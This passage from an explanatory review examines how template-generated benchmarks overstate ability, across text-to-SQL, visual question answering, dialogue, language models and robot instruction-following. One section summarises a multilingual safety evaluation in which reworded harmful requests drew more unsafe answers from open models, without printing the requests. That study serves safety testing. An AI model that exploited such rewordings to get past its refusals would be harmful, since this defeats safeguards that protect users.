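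They also built a system that collects templates from the training queries, picks one for each question and fills its slots with words from the question. It can't produce a query that doesn't fit one of those templates. The table compares this system with a neural network that writes queries piece by piece and can copy names from the question.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template filler, question split | Neural network, question split | Neural network, query split |
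| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80% | 70% | under 1% |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95% | 100% | 4% |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46% | 51% | 32% |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 52% | 59% | 5% |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 57% | 71% | 20% |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0% | 81% | 74% |

In the question split, the template filler beats the neural network on Advising and comes close on several other datasets. The template filler would get nothing right in the query split, where every test query is new. The neural network could in principle build new queries from familiar parts, but in 675 of 705 cases on Advising, its output matched a different query from the dataset, ignoring names.

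Most of these questions came from people, so shared templates are a problem for human-written text as well as generated text. The query split withholds meanings from training, so a good score shows that a system can answer new questions. *EHRSQL* (2023), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, instead tests whether a system can cope with new wordings of known questions. Every question template appears in both its training and test sets, but no rewording appears in both.

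The exception in the table is Academic, where the network's score drops only from 81% to 74%. Academic's builders listed every query that users could make through a publication website's search page, and wrote a sentence for each. All the sentences begin with "return me", followed by what the user wants and any conditions. Since Academic has almost as many distinct queries as questions, the two splits are nearly the same, but that alone can't explain the high score, because two other datasets with little repetition had low scores on both splits. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that Academic's questions are simple and that their parts combine in a regular way. If so, a system can pass a test with withheld queries because the language is so regular, and passing is little evidence of how it would handle people's own wording.

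Testers also have to decide what counts as the same template. WikiSQL, for which a program generated questions and crowd workers reworded them, has 77,840 distinct queries, so splitting the data by query would change very little. But if testers also ignore the names of tables and columns, only 488 patterns remain, and one of them accounts for more than half of the queries. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) uses this stricter definition, so a query about rivers in the training set and one about cities in the test set can't share a structure. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes another option, which is to test on databases the system has never seen.

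The networks in the 2018 experiment learned only from these small datasets. A current language model has already been trained on a great deal of SQL and English, so its accuracy would probably drop much less on withheld templates. A tester can withhold a template from the model's final training but usually can't tell whether its earlier training data contained the same pattern.

### Shortcuts that a model does not take

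If a simple shortcut passes the benchmark, this proves that a high score is possible without the intended ability, but not that a particular model got its score that way. A capable system would also get right the five generated commands that the keyword program answers correctly, so we can't tell from the score alone which method a model used.

To learn whether a model relies on a shortcut, a tester needs items on which the shortcut and the correct reading give different answers. For example, a keyword matcher given "Get rid of this, and don't save" taps Save. The conflicting instructions in LIBERO work the same way, and models responded to them differently. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT almost always followed the scene, while π<sub>0.5</sub> was about as likely to follow the instruction as the scene.

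Xie and Alanwar added a shortcut on purpose, and the model didn't use it. They trained a version of OpenVLA on the Goal suite with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks, so the colour alone identified the task. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the robot followed the instruction 92% of the time, about as often as a robot trained without squares (93%). When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the colour in only 7% to 8% of attempts. They argue that the model didn't learn to use the colours because it had already learned, before this training, to use instructions, which gave the same information.

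## How scores change for question answering, dialogue and text classification

A shortcut in a benchmark shows that its scores could be misleading, but not by how much. Testers can estimate this by rewording the requests without changing their meaning and seeing how a system's score changes. Some of the largest published drops come from studies that changed more than the wording, so interpreting a drop requires knowing what the study kept the same.

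### Three kinds of comparison

| Comparison | Training | Tests | What a difference in scores reflects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording | One system, left unchanged | The same items in two wordings | How much the test's wording matters to this system |
| Transfer | Template sentences | Template sentences, and a separate set of natural ones | Wording, plus any difference in what the items ask and how hard they are |
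| Retraining | Two copies of a system, one for each kind of sentence | Each copy on its own kind | How easily the system learns each kind |

Only the rewording comparison isolates the effect of wording. Suppose a system trained on templates answers 95% of template questions correctly but only 70% of questions written by people. The human-written questions may have been harder or covered topics the templates don't, so the tester can't attribute the whole 25-point gap to wording.

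Retraining changes the system as well as the test. If a second copy practises on people's questions and then gets 93% of them right, natural wording is learnable. The first copy's 95% may still be a poor guide to how it would handle users. (Herzig and Berant's experiment on wording differs again, since only its training questions changed.)

The drop in score when test items are reworded describes only the system tested. A network trained only on templates will usually lose more than a language model trained on much of the web, so the drop means little without a description of the training.

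### How certain is a drop?

Every reworded item has an original, so a tester can compare them pair by pair. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number of items that the system gets right only in the original wording, and c the number it gets right only in the new wording. Then

drop = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error of the drop = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly in their original wording and 860 after rewording, with 70 items right only in the original wording and 30 right only in the new one. The score drops 4 points, with a standard error of 1.0 point and a 95% margin of ±1.9 points. If the tester had used 1,000 different items for the new wording, the margin would have been ±2.8 points. Using the same items in both wordings narrows the margin because items that are easy or hard in both don't add noise to the difference.

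This calculation treats the items as independent, which items from one template are not. The usual correction is

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of items per template and r is the correlation between the results of two items from the same template. If the template makes no difference, r is 0. If all its items succeed or fail together, r is 1, as in the toy example where 24,000 commands amounted to 24 observations.

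A benchmark with 2,000 items from 20 templates has 100 items per template (m = 100). If the correlation between results on items from the same template (r) is 0.2, the effective sample is 2,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 96 items. For a system with 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error grows from 1.3 percentage points to 6. Writing more templates helps, but generating more items from the same 20 hardly does, because at this r the effective sample can never exceed 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100.

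The same correction applies to drops. If the 1,000 pairs above came from 20 templates and the drops within each template had a correlation of only 0.1, the margin would grow from 1.9 to 4.7 points, and the 4-point drop could be chance. A tester who doesn't know this correlation can calculate the drop for each template and estimate the standard error from the variation among those 20 figures.

### People's questions about CLEVR's pictures

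*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) introduced CLEVR-Humans, questions that crowd workers wrote about CLEVR's pictures, and used them to compare how well models transfer to human-written questions. The main model had one part that turned a question into a program, such as "find the red things, then count them", and another that ran the program on the picture. The table compares it with three simpler models. "Practice" means further training on 17,817 of the workers' questions.

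| Model | CLEVR | CLEVR-Humans | CLEVR-Humans, after practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the question but sees no picture | 47.0% | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| Combines the question with the whole picture | 54.3% | 37.7% | 43.2% |
| Also focuses on parts of the picture | 73.2% | 50.4% | 57.6% |
| Turns the question into a program | 95.4% | 54.0% | 66.6% |

The best model lost 41 points, and its lead over the next best shrank from 22 points to under 4. CLEVR's artificial wording may not fully explain these changes, because the workers' questions also differed from CLEVR's in other ways. Workers had instructions to write questions that would be hard for a smart robot. Some questions required information that the model had no way to work out, such as the colour of the object with a unique shape. Workers also used "left" and "right" in a different sense from CLEVR's.

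The model that receives only the question, without the picture, lost 19.5 points. Training it on the workers' questions recovered 9 of them, so the remaining loss is probably due more to answers being harder to guess from the question alone than to unfamiliar phrasing.

Practice also gives a rough idea of how much language mattered to the best model. Its accuracy rose by 12.6 points when practice changed only the part that reads questions and left the part that looks at the picture as it was. The model learned, for instance, that "box" refers to a shape it already knew. Not all of the gain came from learning new wording, because the model also learned to approximate questions that its programs couldn't express exactly. *FiLM* (2017), which describes another model for CLEVR, lists obstruction, superlatives and reflections among the new concepts that a model could handle after practising on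 these questions. The model still had trouble with hypothetical scenarios.

The workers had also seen CLEVR questions before writing their own, which probably pulled their phrasing toward the templates, so it may be closer to CLEVR's than a user's would be. The 41 points also include differences in meaning as well as wording. Some of the workers' questions simply reworded CLEVR's, and scoring those separately would have come much closer to isolating the effect of wording.

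### Hesitations and corrections in restaurant bookings

A series of experiments on dialogue bAbI, a set of restaurant-booking dialogues modelled on the original bAbI, comes closer to that ideal. In the dataset's simplest task, the system asks about cuisine, place, price and number of people, then queries a database with the answers. The vocabulary is only 86 words.

Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon (2017), in *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data*, altered these dialogues with a program that inserted hesitations ("we will be uhm eight"), restarts, and corrections ("with french oh no spanish food"). Each dialogue in the resulting set, bAbI+, has the same correct query as its original, so the two form a pair. Their system was a memory network, which stores the earlier sentences of a dialogue and looks up the relevant ones.

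In *Analysing the potential of seq-to-seq models...*, Hupkes, Bouwmeester and Fernández (2018) repeated the experiment with a different network, which generates each database query word by word, using a mechanism called attention to select the earlier words it draws on. Each network trained on 1,000 dialogues. The table gives the share of queries that were entirely correct.

| Trained on | Tested on | Memory network | Network with attention |
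| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bAbI | bAbI | 100% | 100% |
| bAbI | bAbI+ | 28% | 50.4% |
| bAbI+ | bAbI+ | 53% | 98.7% |
| bAbI+ | bAbI | 99% | 99.2% |

For networks trained on the clean dialogues, this comparison tests the effect of rewording, and both networks did very badly. A perfect score on bAbI did not predict that they would fail half or more of the queries when the dialogues included "uhm" and "oh no".

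Two studies that trained systems on bAbI+ reached opposite conclusions. Shalyminov and colleagues' memory network reached only 53% after training on bAbI+, and only 80.5% even with 100,000 training dialogues. They concluded that learning to handle natural speech this way may be impractical. Hupkes and colleagues then reached 98.7% with a fairly simple network trained on the original 1,000 dialogues, which showed that the low score was due to the memory network rather than the dialogues.

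Hupkes and colleagues also traced the errors in the rewording comparison. The network trained on clean dialogues made almost no mistakes in its queries when the test contained hesitations and restarts but no corrections. Corrections caused errors because they mention two values for the same detail. Given "six oh no eight", the network booked for six, yet in the same dialogue it correctly chose "cheap" over "moderate". It seemed to pick between the two values at random. This diagnosis is more useful to a developer than the overall drop because it shows which kind of utterance to collect or add.

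bAbI+ is itself a rule-generated benchmark, despite the words "natural data" in the title of Shalyminov and colleagues' paper. Its program inserts corrections from a fixed set of templates, always within a single utterance and always with a phrase like "sorry" or "oh no". In a large collection of real telephone conversations, only 18.5% of corrections contain such a phrase. When Hupkes and colleagues removed these phrases from the test, their network's accuracy was still 97%, which suggests that it did not rely on them. But people correct themselves in more ways than this program does. As with the original bAbI, failure is more informative than success, so the 50-point and 72-point drops are better evidence than the 98.7%.

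### Commands to virtual assistants

Template sentences can be useful for training even when they would make a poor test. In *Genie*, Campagna, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a system that turns commands for a virtual assistant into small programs, such as one that fetches a cat picture and posts it on Facebook. Developers wrote templates that generated commands along with their programs, and crowd workers reworded a sample of the commands. After training on both the generated and the reworded commands, the system got 62% of realistic user commands right, and 63% of commands from IFTTT, a website where people connect online services with "if this, then that" rules.

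Campagna and colleagues call the generated commands clunky, but adding them to the rewordings in the training data raised accuracy by 15% on the realistic commands and 17% on the IFTTT commands. The assistant supports hundreds of thousands of programs, far more than workers could reword, and the system learns from the generated commands how the parts of a program fit together.

The 62% is a direct estimate of how well the assistant handles realistic commands. Measuring how much a template test would have overstated this would require testing the same commands in template wording too, because a high score on the generated commands alone could partly reflect easier requests.

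*NATURE* (Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) reversed the rewording comparison by having a program alter people's commands. The systems had to classify each command by intent, such as playing music, and label details such as a playlist's name. The program made one change to each command, of the kinds shown here for "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist".

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Filler at the start | "okay so add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" |
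| Phrase at the end | "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist if you can" |
| Different verb | "play tune to sxsw fresh playlist" |
| Different adjective | "add tune to sxsw cool playlist" |
| Similar-sounding word | "add tua to sxsw fresh playlist" |

Accuracy fell by up to 40%. The first two changes are harmless, and a system that fails on them has a real weakness. The others are more doubtful, because "play" is a different request from "add", and a "cool" playlist may well be different from a "fresh" one. The program used a language model to find replacement words that could fill the gap, and such words don't always mean the same thing as the original. The candidates to replace "large" in "is it large?" included "dangerous". A system that changes its answer after such a replacement may be interpreting the new sentence correctly, but its answer still counts as wrong under the answer key.

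The team tested one version with random changes and a harder one, designed to be close to a worst case, in which the program picked whichever change most reduced another model's confidence in the right answer. The mix of changes in the harder version varies a lot between datasets. For ATIS, a set of flight enquiries, 75% of the changes replace a word with a supposed synonym. For SNIPS, a set of assistant commands that includes the playlist example, 65% only add fillers. A drop on SNIPS is therefore better evidence of a weakness than an equal drop on ATIS.

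### Current language models and reworded questions

Except for the pretrained model inside one of the NATURE systems, these networks were trained on only one small dataset. Language models are trained on far more varied wording, so their scores should fall much less when a test is reworded. Recent evidence mostly supports this, although their scores do still fall.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reword about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks five times each, leaving the answer options unchanged. They then gave every version to 34 models. Across the different wordings, the average model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from history to law, 28 models scored lower on the reworded questions,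 five scored about the same and one scored higher, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

The count of 28 shows the direction of the effect better than its size. For each model, the team drew 1,000 random mixtures of wordings and checked whether the original score fell within the middle half of the resulting scores. With thousands of questions, the mixtures all score about the same, so even a small drop puts the original outside that range.

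Consistency is also a poor sign of ability among the weakest models. Four of them had exactly the same scores on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as if each had always picked the same option. A model that does this is perfectly consistent because its answers don't depend on the question. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, which suggests that inconsistency decreases as models improve. The strongest models in the study, such as Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B, are far behind today's best.

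Two other explanations could account for part of the drops. All six benchmarks appeared between 2017 and 2020, so the models may have memorised some of the original questions, and rewording them would remove an advantage unrelated to understanding. Lunardi and colleagues found a weak tendency for older benchmarks to show more drops, but six benchmarks are too few to establish it. The rewordings may also have changed the meaning of some questions. GPT-4o mini had instructions to avoid negations, which is hard to do with a question like "Which of these is not a mammal?", and people had not yet checked the rewordings.

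None of the six is a rule-generated benchmark, so the study measures sensitivity to wording in general and is useful as a baseline. Suppose a model loses 7 points when people reword a benchmark's template sentences and 3 points when they reword natural sentences in the same way. Only 4 of the 7 points are specific to the templates, but a tester who reworded only the template sentences would attribute all 7 to them.

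The wording of the answers can matter as much as the wording of the questions. In many multiple-choice tests, software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer's text after the question, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. An unusual phrase in the right answer may therefore cause the model to miss it. For instance, models tend to assign a higher probability to "speed of movement" than to "the rate of the motion".

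In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of phrasing by training two small models on different wordings of the same documents. One model read the English originals, and the other read a version machine-translated into Spanish and back. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the first scored 72.3% and the second 70.0%. The team then used a method they call ParaEval, which gives each answer option up to six wordings and counts only the most probable one. With ParaEval, the models scored 70.4% and 70.3%.

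So a difference of more than two points, which could be mistaken for better knowledge, came almost entirely from familiarity with the benchmark's phrasing. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the correction turned the first model's 4.4-point lead into a 1.3-point deficit. ParaEval reduced the effect of wording in both cases, but it evidently adds some error of its own.

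The team also reworded the right and wrong answers separately. Using the most favourable wording of each right answer raised the small English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, and using the most favourable wording of each wrong answer lowered it by about 12. These figures are extreme because only one set of answers got its best wording each time, but they show how much a benchmark author's choice of words can change a score. Open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters showed similar effects. Janeiro and colleagues also cite Brittlebench, another study from 2026, in which rewording prompts without changing their meaning lowered leading models' performance by up to 12%.

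ARC-Easy and HellaSwag aren't rule-generated benchmarks either. A template makes this problem worse in one respect, because it repeats the same phrase in hundreds of items. In a benchmark with many authors, the effects of particular phrases on a model's score should partly cancel out. If a generator always writes "the rate of the motion", a model that handles that phrase poorly will lose points repeatedly.

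### Templates in tests of safety and bias

Some of the best direct evidence about templates and current models comes from a safety study, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), which tested whether open models would comply with harmful requests in up to 60 languages. The researchers had a language model replace the harmful words in requests from WildGuardMix and HarmBench with slots. That model then translated the resulting templates, reworded each one twice, and filled the slots with new words. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by another language model.

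| Model | WildGuardMix, main template | WildGuardMix, rewordings | HarmBench, main template | HarmBench, rewordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 9.3 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 9.3 | 11.2 | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| Apertus-70B | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.0 | 11.8 |

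On the WildGuardMix requests, the rewordings drew more unsafe answers from all seven models, by 0.06 to 3.69 points. For Apertus-70B, that is almost a third more unsafe answers than with the main templates alone. On HarmBench, the changes ranged from a drop of 3.10 points to a rise of 0.01. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a HarmBench request is a single direct sentence, which a rewording mostly repeats, while a WildGuardMix request tends to be long and to wrap the harmful part in some other framing, which a rewording can change.

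The HarmBench result also depends on how the results are averaged. For Olmo, the rewordings drew fewer unsafe answers in total, but they did worse than the main template in 3,351 combinations of request and language and better in only 2,795. A small number of requests with very high failure rates dominate the total. Both ways of averaging are valid, so a tester should choose one before seeing the results.

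Prompts from the same template tended to fail together. Each WildGuardMix template had up to five fillings. For Apertus-70B, every filling drew an unsafe answer in 5.8% of templates, compared with an expected 0.14% if the fillings had failed independently. In 74.2% of templates, no filling did. The beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for grouped results, matches the 5.8% and 74.2% figures when the correlation between results from the same template (r) is about 0.6. At that correlation, five prompts from one template carry about as much information as 1.5 independent prompts (5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6)).

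The templates are also related to one another, which makes the results even less certain. The WildGuardMix test has 307,565 harmful prompts in 44 languages, but they all derive from 500 requests, about 600 prompts for each. Neuwinger and colleagues' significance tests treat each combination of request and language as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The agreement among all seven models is somewhat reassuring, but they were all tested on the same 500 requests.

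Even when correlation is high, testing only one filling per template can miss unsafe answers. Apertus-70B answered unsafely on 14.4% of templates when only the first filling was counted, but on 25.8% when a template counted as unsafe if any of its fillings produced an unsafe answer. New requests are more useful than new fillings for estimating an average failure rate, but extra fillings matter a great deal for finding out whether a template can ever produce an unsafe answer.

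Tests for social bias also often use templates, and they need the same care with error bars. In an invented example, a tester checks whether a classifier rates sentences as negative more often when they contain names associated with one group. The tester puts 1,000 names from each of two groups into ten templates, such as "[Name] told me about the meeting". The classifier rates 21% of the first group's sentences as negative and 19% of the second's. With 10,000 sentences per group, the usual margin of error is 1.1 points, so the 2-point gap looks statistically significant.

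Now suppose that the gaps in the ten templates are 9, 7, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −4 points. Their average is still 2, but the margin of error based on the variation between templates is 3.1 points, so another ten templates might show no average gap or one in the opposite direction. The 9-point gap is too large to be due to chance with 1,000 names per group, so the classifier does treat the groups differently in that sentence. The tester can't yet tell whether it does so on average across the sentences people write, and can't find out by adding more names to the same ten templates.

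## How scores change for commands to robots and screen interfaces

Commands are a good test of understanding because a tester can check what the system does. After "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", the drawer is either open or shut, and there are no answer options whose unusual phrasing could distort the score. But a robot can fail for reasons unrelated to language, such as dropping a bowl, so the tester needs its success rate with the original wording as a baseline.

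Command benchmarks also tend to repeat a few fixed sentences. LIBERO's four usual suites contain 40 instructions, and developers train and test robots on the same 40. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) mentions a very small robot model that uses a lookup table of 40 task numbers in place of language and scores 95.8% on LIBERO.

### Agents trained on templates and instructed by people

*Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of how agents trained on template commands handle commands from people. The agents learned by trial and error in a simulated 3D room, from commands like "Put a mug on the tray". To collect natural commands, the team showed annotators a room with one red object and one white one. The annotators had to ask somebody to place the red object on the white one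 without mentioning the colours. They saw no sentence they could copy, and they used 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates.

The table compares agents that learned language only from the templates with agents that used BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. For some agents, the team added typing errors to the training commands by replacing 1% of characters with characters from neighbouring keys.

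| Agent | Template commands | Both nouns replaced by synonyms | People's commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templates only | 98% | 10% | 42% |
| Templates only, with typing errors | 97% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT | 99% | 47% | 43% |
| BERT, with typing errors | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| Human players | | | 69% |

An agent acting at random would score 17%. The four agents score within two points of one another on template commands but up to 28 points apart on people's commands. BERT alone made the agent much better at handling synonyms but hardly any better at handling people's commands, which also contain typing errors. A test that only swaps synonyms would therefore have been misleading about how well this agent handles people's commands.

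The human players' 69% comes from a trial with only five people, but it helps interpret the agents' failures. Some annotators had misidentified the object, and one wrote "Put the tractor on the bed" about a train. Others wrote commands that were clear in a room with one movable object but ambiguous in the test rooms, which had three. The best agent's 28-point drop therefore comes partly from commands that nobody could have followed reliably.

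### 4,092 ways of giving ten commands

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) is the most detailed recent test of this kind. It reworded each of the ten instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite about 400 times, varying the wording of the object and the action separately, and left the scenes and success criteria unchanged.

| What changes | Examples for "Turn on the stove" |
| --- | --- |
| Object, with an added word | "Turn on the gas stove" |
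| Object, with another name | "Turn on the cooktop" |
| Action, with other words | "Fire up the stove" |
| Action, with another sentence structure | "Go to the stove and turn it on" |
| Action, expressed indirectly | "I need the stove turned on", "The stove is still off" |

The paraphrases fall into 43 types. Three change only the object, ten change only the action, and the other 30 combine one of each. Of the 4,092 paraphrases, 259 change only the object, 870 only the action, and 2,963 both.

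Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the paraphrases. In separate steps, it reworded the action or the object, checked the result, combined pairs of changes and checked again. Fifteen people then judged a random sample of 205 paraphrases. In 204 cases, a majority agreed that the paraphrase asked the robot to do the same thing as the original instruction. At least 12 of the 15 agreed in 183 cases, and most of the doubtful cases were indirect requests. The judges saw the original instruction next to each paraphrase, which must have made indirect requests easier to interpret, since someone who hears only "The stove is still off" might not realize it is a request to turn the stove on.

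Kim and colleagues tested seven model configurations and ran every paraphrase five times on each. The fourth column below covers paraphrases that keep the object's name, and the fifth covers those that replace it with a synonym, however the action is worded. The last column gives the share of failures in which the arm took a clearly wrong path.

| Configuration | Original instructions | All paraphrases | Object name kept | Object renamed | Wrong path |
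| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 89.4% | 63.8% | 92.5% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 97.6% | 71.4% | 88.5% | 56.0% | 91.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 97.9% | 64.7% | 90.0% | 41.7% | 95.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 90.4% | 39.4% | 90.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 80.2% | 46.1% | 86.3% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 66.2% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
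| π<sub>0.5</sub>, language part frozen | 78.6% | 39.1% | 50.0% | 30.2% | 79.5% |

Scores drop by 22.8 to 51.9 points on paraphrased instructions. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and VLA-Adapter score almost the same on the original instructions but differ by 30 points on the paraphrases. More recent tests show a similar spread, with scores from 51% to 82% in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026).

Renaming the object lowers scores the most in six of the seven configurations. The most extreme case is OpenVLA-OFT, which loses only about 8 points across all kinds of action wording when the stove is still called a "stove", but another 48 when it is called a "range". This is probably because LIBERO's Goal instructions always use the same name for each object, so the robot has never needed to learn that a stove can have two names. Changing the verb lowers scores less because there is little to do with a stove in these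 scenes except turn it on or put something on it.

VLA-Adapter and the frozen version of π<sub>0.5</sub> fit this pattern less well. They lose about 30 points even when the object keeps its name, so unfamiliar action wording is a serious problem for them too. Indirect requests are the hardest, with success falling from 82.7% with the original action wording to about 48% with questions and hints, averaged over all configurations and over kept and renamed objects.

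To find out how the robots fail, Kim and colleagues compared the gripper's path in each failed attempt with the average path of the successful ones. They counted a failure as a near miss if its path was no farther from the average than the most unusual successful path. Even by this generous definition, 80% to 96% of the failures were not near misses, and the arm was usually moving to do something else.

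Arora and colleagues' robot, also called CoBoVLA, makes such mistakes easier to trace because it first converts the instruction into a short code, and the parts that control the arm never receive the words. In 181 attempts at LIBERO-Para, the robot assigned the instruction the code of a different task, and in 175 of these it carried out that other task. When "sideboard" replaced "cabinet" in "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", the robot moved the bowl to the plate for 32 of the 34 paraphrases.

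### How far a paraphrase is from the original

A success rate gives the same credit for "carefully turn on the stove" as for "Is the range hot yet?" Kim and colleagues therefore calculate a distance between each paraphrase and its original, from the similarity of their words and of their grammar:

distance = 1 − (word similarity + structural similarity) ÷ 2

For the word similarity, software takes each content word of the original and finds the word in the paraphrase with the closest meaning, on a scale where identical words score 1. It then averages these scores. For the structural similarity, it draws a tree of the grammatical relations in each sentence and counts the edits that turn one tree into the other:

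structural similarity = 1 − edits ÷ (words in the original + words in the paraphrase)

The distance between "turn on the stove" and "turn on the range" is 0.36, which is one minus the average of their word similarity and structural similarity (1 − (0.66 + 0.62) ÷ 2). The content words in the first command are "turn" and "stove". "Turn" appears in both commands and scores 1, while the closest match for "stove" is "range", which scores about 0.32. The word similarity is the average of these scores, 0.66. Kim and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.62, which corresponds to three edits in eight words (1 − 3 ÷ 8).

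A count of three edits is surprising because the two commands have the same structure. The software probably analysed "on" as part of the verb in one command and as a preposition in the other. With no edits, the distance would be 0.17. "Carefully turn on the stove" keeps both content words and needs one edit in nine words, which gives a distance of 0.06.

The measure is more reliable when averaged over many paraphrases than for a single pair. In all seven configurations, paraphrase types with a greater average distance had lower success rates, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.88.

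Kim and colleagues' PRIDE score weights each success by the paraphrase's distance from the original instruction, so difficult paraphrases count for more. This lowers VLA-Adapter's score from 46.3% to 36.1% and π<sub>0.5</sub>'s from 71.4% to 65.4%. VLA-Adapter's successes are evidently concentrated among the easy paraphrases. Kim and colleagues chose to weight changes in words and grammar equally, but the results suggest that renaming an object should count for more than rearranging a sentence.

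### Why another study found that robots ignore instructions

LIBERO-Para's results seem to contradict those of LIBERO-Plus, from which Fei and colleagues concluded that robots tend to ignore language. Some of the rewordings in LIBERO-Plus were far stranger than LIBERO-Para's, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. Yet OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points on LIBERO-Plus's rewordings, less than half of what it lost on LIBERO-Para.

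LIBERO-Plus averages over all four suites, including those where the robot can infer the task from the scene, while LIBERO-Para uses only the Goal suite, where the robot needs the instruction. A robot that ignores language when the scene is enough will look robust to rewording in those suites, but it can still be fragile to rewording in Goal.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested this explanation by giving robots the instruction for a different task and counting how often they still completed the scene's usual one. From this they calculated how much of a robot's success depends on the instruction:

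language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) ÷ success with the right instruction

For OpenVLA-OFT, the language share is 2% on the Object suite and 100% on Goal. If a paraphrase is no worse than an instruction for the wrong task, it can therefore lower the model's score by at most about 2 points on Object, but it could reduce the score to zero on Goal.

The measured losses are consistent with this. OpenVLA-OFT and π<sub>0.5</sub> had clearly measurable losses only on Goal, where they dropped 10.4 and 7.2 points. These losses are small compared with a language share of 100%, so on Goal both models use the instruction and can follow most rewordings of it.

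The older OpenVLA model has a language share of at least 97% on every suite, and rewording cost it between 15.6 and 38.0 points. It was also the model that lost most from rewording in LIBERO-Plus, where it fell from 76.5% to 26.8%. So whether a robot ignores its instructions depends on the robot as well as the suite, and Fei and colleagues' average over ten models and four suites combines very different cases. (The language share is an upper limit, because a wrong instruction can also lead a robot astray when it could have managed without one.)

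### How much of the drop comes from narrow training

Final training for the robots in these studies used one sentence per task. They might therefore do worse on paraphrases because of that narrow training, or because the paraphrases are harder to understand or differ slightly in meaning. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues gave copies of OpenVLA about an hour of extra training. One copy was trained on the original recordings of the Spatial tasks, but with 210 rewordings of the ten instructions. Another received the same amount of training with only the original instructions.

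| OpenVLA on the Spatial suite | Original instructions | Paraphrases | Paraphrases withheld from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Extra training with the original instructions | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Extra training with rewordings | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

Training with rewordings removed the whole loss, while training without them, as a control, did not. The robot still relied on its instructions after this training, since it completed the usual task in only 2.8% of attempts when given an instruction for the wrong one. On the Goal suite, training with rewordings reduced the loss from 36.8 points to 4.0, while the control's loss was 43.6 points.

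One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases used in the tests had changed the task. But excluding these hardly affected the losses, and the robot did no worse on them than on the accurate ones. It seems to have struggled because the sentences were unfamiliar, whether or not they were good paraphrases. The withheld paraphrases are a limited test of natural wording because a language model wrote them too, mostly adding polite phrases and openers.

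Training on more tasks does not make up for a lack of varied wording. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on four suites had seen four times as many tasks as the version trained on Goal, each with a fixed instruction, but its score fell by almost exactly as much on the paraphrases. Freezing the language part of π<sub>0.5</sub> during training, which might have preserved what it had learned from other text, did not help either.

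The design of the robot matters too. Arora and colleagues trained CoBoVLA's language stage on 27,222 paraphrases written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it then scored 81.1% on LIBERO-Para, about 10 points below its score on the original instructions. SmolVLA, a small model that processes words and images together, practised on the same paraphrases. Its success on a sample of LIBERO-Para rose from 8% to only 36.5%, and it lost 16 points on the original instructions. (The team removed the 74 training sentences that also occur in LIBERO-Para. But both sets come from language models, which may prefer similar wordings, so people's commands could be harder for CoBoVLA than its score suggests.)

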